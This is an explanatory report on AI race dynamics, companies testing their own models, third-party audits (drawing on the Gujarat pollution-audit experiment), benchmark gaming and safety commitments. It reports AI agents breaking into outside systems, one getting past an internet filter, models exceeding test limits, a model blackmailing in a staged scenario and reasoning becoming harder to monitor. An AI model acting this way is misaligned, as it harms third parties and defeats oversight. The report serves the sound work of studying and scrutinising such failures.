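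Every participant had a rival, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more carefully people would have played alone. The players also risked only their own winnings. The experiment best supports the idea that corner-cutting spreads by imitation, as with the developers in Han and colleagues' model who copy their opponent's last move. If AI executives behave similarly, a visible lapse at one company could lower standards at others, though visible care might also raise them.

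### Pressure on the companies in 2026

These models assume that a lead is valuable to developers, which is the easiest of their assumptions to establish for real companies. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep offering better AI models to justify their valuations and to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and can be cheaper to run. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which is further evidence that a lead is valuable.

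There is less evidence that this pressure has reduced precaution. Mills describes the pressure in general terms and doesn't identify a test that a company skipped or shortened because of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told her that people inside the companies continually debate whether they should stop. His account suggests that they feel the conflict, but it doesn't show how the conflict affects any particular release.

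In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. He called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

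He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His view depends on how productive the research would be, and the case for slowing down is weaker if companies would spend the time on something else.

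Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. This is consistent with the race models, because a company gives up much less of its lead by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, which Amodei wants companies to do together.

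Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive.

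These replies fit the theory that each company would accept a slower race if the others did too, but they don't commit any company to slowing down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale. Warning that one's own product is dangerous seems unlikely to reassure investors, though it might attract those who take the warning as proof of the product's power.

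### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, an effect he calls the "race to the top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives his fullest account of it. In his view, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Its practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices.

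When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this weakens the trade-off between capability and safety, because a company that takes more care also hires better researchers.

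OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a public example of the same effect. Otherwise the evidence is mostly Amodei's recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring story but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think doing so will help them fit in at Anthropic. Recruitment can also only reward practices that candidates can see and care about.

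A more serious objection is that the argument justifies racing. Amodei writes that a company has more influence over others' standards when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company can have some influence from behind. thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore pulling its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If even the best practices from the first race are inadequate, as he believes, they don't justify the second. A company can also promote good practices from second place, so it doesn't need to lead.

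Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument. This confidence is a form of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, since each developer thinks the world would be worse off if another won. Two companies that believed this of each other would take greater risks to win than two that only wanted the same market and trusted each other's methods. Amodei's further claim that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first has the same effect on a larger scale.

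This does not refute the argument for a race to the top. A careful company that stayed out of the race might have left it to less careful ones, and in the model a leader with a large enough lead can take full precautions without losing. Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk depends on how much it has raised other companies' standards and how much it has sped them up. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. If so, that would be evidence of sincerity, but not of how much the company has changed its competitors' standards or speed.

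### Slowing down together

Two rivals could both gain from agreeing to be careful. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and both teams have an enmity of 0.6. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of success and an expected payoff of 0.5. The second team values the leader's success at 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If both commit to complete safety, the leader still wins, and the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.4.

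But the second team could do even better by cheating. If the leader takes every precaution, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7. The leader, knowing this, would hesitate to keep its side of the bargain. Companies therefore have little reason to trust a promise to slow down unless each can detect cheating early enough to respond.

Amodei presents the embedded evaluators as a way to solve this problem and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They could also confirm that a company was keeping its promises without telling competitors how capable its next model was, which matters if knowing that the race is close encourages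 companies to cut corners.

Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the most advanced models and let developers that are behind catch up. This would protect smaller companies from a rule written to benefit the leaders. But it would also shrink the leaders' advantage, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller advantage takes fewer precautions. Such a scheme would therefore need to require specific precautions as well as a slower pace.

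Rivals might also agree to a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because each side would lose by breaking it. The paper is about competition between great powers. Companies that tried something similar would also have to comply with competition law.

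### Competition law

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways AI companies could cooperate on safety. They could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to one another, share safety methods, pool computing power, write common standards, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. The paper also examines legal concerns, including restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

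An agreed pause would relieve a race between developers most directly, but under antitrust law it also looks most like a restriction on output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would have to keep using older ones, whatever the companies' motives. Telling a competitor about a new way to defeat a safeguard, on the other hand, need not reduce what anyone can buy. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers a coordinated and verified pause of the kind Anthropic had raised, and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

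A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies could argue that a short pause after a failed safety test is narrower and better justified than that ban, but they would be taking a legal risk. Felstead thinks that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation.

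Legal suspicion of agreements between competitors is well founded. Companies that meet to discuss when to release their models could also discuss prices, or adopt standards that only the largest of them could satisfy. An exemption for any agreement labelled "safety" would invite abuse. Felstead instead suggests legislation modelled on existing arrangements for information sharing and joint research, together with official guidance. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

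In February 2026, the US antitrust agencies opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued in its comment that the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to reduce consumers' welfare, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A shared testing programme would probably meet that standard. An agreement to pause AI development would meet it only if the agencies counted the disasters it might prevent, many of which would harm people who are not the companies' customers.

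Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the pace of AI development themselves, because companies can obey a law without colluding. A law would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and his November essay outlines possible legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

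By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. In December, thezvi praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but said that neither was giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. The limits on speed would still require a government willing to impose them, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

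## What happens when companies test and report on their own models

A company racing to release a model usually also judges whether the model is safe enough to release, which gives it a conflict of interest. Developers invite other organisations to test their models (third-party evaluation), but the developers mostly set the terms.

### From the first test to the release

A developer's interests can affect the outcome even if everyone tells the truth, because testing an AI model requires many judgment calls. According to researchers interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), test results often fail to predict how an AI system will behave in the real world, and they become less accurate as systems grow more complex. The developer's employees have to decide what a result means when there is no clear scientific answer.

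Companies that test their own models choose which dangers to test for, and they can only get bad results about those dangers. Some publish no safety tests at all. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the accompanying document mentioned none. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or kept the results private.

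The company also decides how thoroughly to test a model. To learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers give it tools, vary their instructions and let it try again when it fails. A model that fails after a day of testing may succeed after a month, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation saves time mainly in finding dangers for which someone has already written a test.

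Developers usually decide for themselves which results are bad enough to matter, by setting thresholds in their frontier safety policies. If a policy says that a model must not give "substantial" help to a novice, the company can argue about what counts as substantial after it has seen the result.

The company's interests can also affect how carefully it checks a result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a single run of a safety test. A bad result might come from a software bug, so a responsible team would want to check it. If the team repeats the test after each bad result, up to three runs in all, and accepts the first good one, the model's chance of passing rises to 49% (assuming the runs are independent). Each repeat is reasonable, but the team never rechecks a good result. Developers also fix models that fail and retest them, and a fix may teach a model to pass that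 particular test without removing the underlying fault.

Even a careful company may read too much into reassuring evidence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing and other problems. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

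The developer then decides what to publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge their relevance. A developer may also control what the testers publish. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post because METR had seen confidential information.

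Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, and may release it before outsiders have finished testing it, or even started. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. The timing is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't establish its motive. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it.

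### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

It is hard to tell from such cases how much the conflict of interest matters, because nobody knows what the same people would have reported under different terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effect directly in another industry. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, often paying less than the readings would have cost to take.

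The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules. Each of these factories had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and paid from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to these repeat readings, which the researchers called backchecks.

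Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit. Backchecks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

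Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. A few very high readings at factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they believed the high readings were genuine.

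The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions. These factories also had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or had its electricity cut off more than 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

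Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. They expected the changes to work best together, because higher pay alone might not help if nobody checked the auditors, and backchecks might not help if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

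### What carries over to AI

The same audit firms in Gujarat gave more accurate reports when their clients could no longer choose or pay them, and this is the experiment's most relevant result for AI. Changing the terms of an evaluation may therefore do more good than looking for evaluators with stronger principles. The experiment does not show that AI evaluators are as unreliable as those auditors, some of whom apparently invented readings. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators.

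The Gujarat reform also relied on auditors and backcheckers measuring the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would secretly work against its developer. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests of this behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. If two evaluators disagreed about a model, it would be difficult to tell whether one was biased or they had tested different things.

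Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, whereas only a handful of small organisations specialise in testing frontier models. Above all, Gujarat's regulator could punish factories, and accurate reports reduced pollution where punishment was likely. A more accurate report on an AI model may therefore achieve little if nobody outside the company can act on it.

### Benchmarks and who pays for them

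Developers want low scores on tests for danger but high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability that help them attract customers and investors. The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by asking users to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

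Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability because every score includes some luck. If the luck in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average (assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed). The published score would be real, but readers would misjudge the model unless they knew about the other 26 scores.

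Large companies also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers had an interest in the result because they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The researchers disclosed this and recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private versions. A similar rule for safety tests would require developers to report how many times they ran each test and every result.

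A developer can also have a financial interest in the benchmark itself. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, but the model, the problem set and the computing power all differed from those in OpenAI's test.

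Benchmark creators have a good reason to keep problems secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers. But outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term private evaluators for organisations that hide some or all of their testing process, and includes Chatbot Arena among them. Who funds these organisations matters more than it would if anyone could repeat their tests.

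### Evaluators' ties to the companies

An evaluator that a developer doesn't pay can still depend on it for access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Mills reports that people also distrust some evaluators for their close ties to the industry and for sharing investors and funders with it.

Some of these ties are commercial. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

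OpenAI has a similar relationship with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests some independence. But Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

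Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three staff members, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

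### When companies publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish results that count against them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor, thereby admitting that one of its safeguards had weakened. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about this, because the public doesn't normally see the full reasoning.

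Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. It also let METR review its risk report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the report included, but METR says they had no editorial control over the report. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents after testing it for three weeks.

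These cases show that developers publish some unfavourable results, but outsiders can't tell how many others developers hide. Some of the bad news would have come out anyway, since the victim of a break-in can report it.

Alarming results can serve as advertising for a model's power. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed models in a fictional scenario designed to elicit blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 committed it. Transformer notes that most of the coverage failed to mention how hard the researchers had tried to get this result. The researchers replied that extreme cases help identify real dangers. The disclosure about Astra is harder to dismiss as advertising, because a model that is difficult to monitor is not obviously a better product. But although OpenAI disclosed the problem, it released Astra without waiting for a solution.

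### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work alongside a company's employees, can look for evidence that the company might not think to share, and could find problems it never made a claim about. Ordinary outside tests often start from the company's claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them.

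In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice, and usually cannot see the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

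Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Both companies have legitimate secrets to protect, especially from evaluators who may also work with their competitors, but information about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

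OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

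As Zvi points out, the evaluators cannot see the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, which is far less access than Altman promised. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Zvi considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

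Access is of limited use without enough time and staff. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were less reliable than human researchers. Outside testing can also create risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended limits of tests run by two external partners, partly because of how those tests were set up. Evaluators therefore need secure facilities as well as independence.

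### Compulsory audits

These arrangements all depend on the developer's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the main American developers signed in September 2026, includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. Illinois SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 addresses auditors through a state registry.

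Gujarat already required audits and certified auditors before the experiment began. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Many misreported anyway, because the factories chose and paid them. A law that requires AI companies to hire a registered auditor could fail in the same way. A registry could still help by excluding unqualified auditors and requiring the rest to disclose their financial ties.

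To follow Gujarat's reform more closely, a government could require developers to pay into a common fund, have a public body assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where it takes time to learn how a client works, which seems sensible for frontier AI. But there are so few qualified evaluators that the public body might have little choice about whom to assign, and might struggle to find a second team with no ties to the first.

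There are other ways to pay evaluators. Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the most direct financial pressure, but not pressure from donors with ties to AI companies. Governments can pay for testing from taxes, as the UK does through AISI, but AISI still missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release. A publicly funded evaluator would therefore also need a legal right to examine models. Otherwise, a developer could still choose its evaluators by deciding whom to give access to.

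The law would also have to settle what auditors check. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws on the company's experience to advise on designing good tests. Such advice is useful, but a developer has an interest in the standards that others use to judge it. If auditors check only whether a company has followed its own safety policy, the company can pass by making fewer commitments in that policy.

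## How safety commitments and company structures hold up under commercial pressure

A developer that writes its own safety policy can also rewrite it. It is most likely to want to do so when keeping a promise starts to cost money, for instance when it would have to hold back a model after a competitor has released a similar one. Developers have tried to bind themselves in advance by publishing their promises, which makes a change of mind visible, and by adopting ownership structures that give power over the company to people with no financial stake in it.

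A promise restrains a company only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. The company might be fined, lose employees who joined because of the promise, or be publicly embarrassed. If the wording is so vague that nobody can tell whether the company broke its promise, it may lose almost nothing by doing so.

### How the promises changed

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute [processing power] we've secured to date" over four years. "To date" limited the promise to a share of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's supply then grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

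In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to getting even its promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Both of the team's leaders left that month. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team, saying it was spreading the work across its research groups. The pledge had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could fall behind for a long time without clearly breaking it.

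In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that safeguards on its own models would prevent less harm once similarly dangerous models were available elsewhere. This is partly right, since a filter on one chatbot achieves little if a criminal can use another that is just as good. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

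In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safety measures those models required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

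That argument follows from the theory of racing, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the pledge. Other companies had also followed its example, at least on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies two months before Anthropic's revision. Nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Meta, for instance, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the danger.

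All 12 policies also allowed for updates. Companies need to update their policies as they learn more about the dangers, but they can also use updates to remove a promise shortly before it would bind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revisions also make each company's caution depend on its competitors. If every developer adopted such a condition, one careless company could give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

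### Scoring the companies

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

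A company that scored zero may have had good security but kept the details private. The low scores therefore show how little outsiders could verify, which is a problem in itself when outside scrutiny is the only way to enforce a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies on their practices, whatever they have promised, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still get a low grade. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its choice of questions reflects its concerns.

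### When companies did hold back

In 2026, several developers delayed or cancelled work for safety reasons. These cases are evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much each company gave up and whether it acted before outsiders discovered a problem.

OpenAI's August pause in training followed a disclosure by another company. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The delay seems to have been short, because GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September.

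During the same period, OpenAI's written policy may have had some effect. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards at this level even during development. The company did roughly what it had promised, though it might have acted after the attack anyway.

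OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, disclosed by OpenAI only hours before, in which the company's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI reported these events itself, but it was already under scrutiny because of Hugging Face. It did not publish an estimate of what the pause cost.

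The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision affected a whole product, and no outsider is known to have found the fault first. Anthropic had released a new model six days earlier, so waiting carried a competitive risk. But businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution.

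Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. It didn't say what the pause cost, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. No public incident is known to have forced the delay, but the evidence is his own account, which he gave while arguing that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

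Anthropic has also kept a commitment at a more obvious cost. In February 2026, the month it dropped the pause pledge, it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company evidently accepts some losses for its principles, but the government was only one customer, and a long pause in development would have put the whole business at risk.

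### OpenAI's board and its replacement

OpenAI originally gave control of its business to the board of a non-profit, whose directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees. He came back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

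*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about AI safety. The episode therefore shows that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to use it, not that investors overruled a safety decision. A board's power is of little use if most of the staff will leave when the board exercises it, and TIME notes that OpenAI's staff held valuable shares in the company.

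In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

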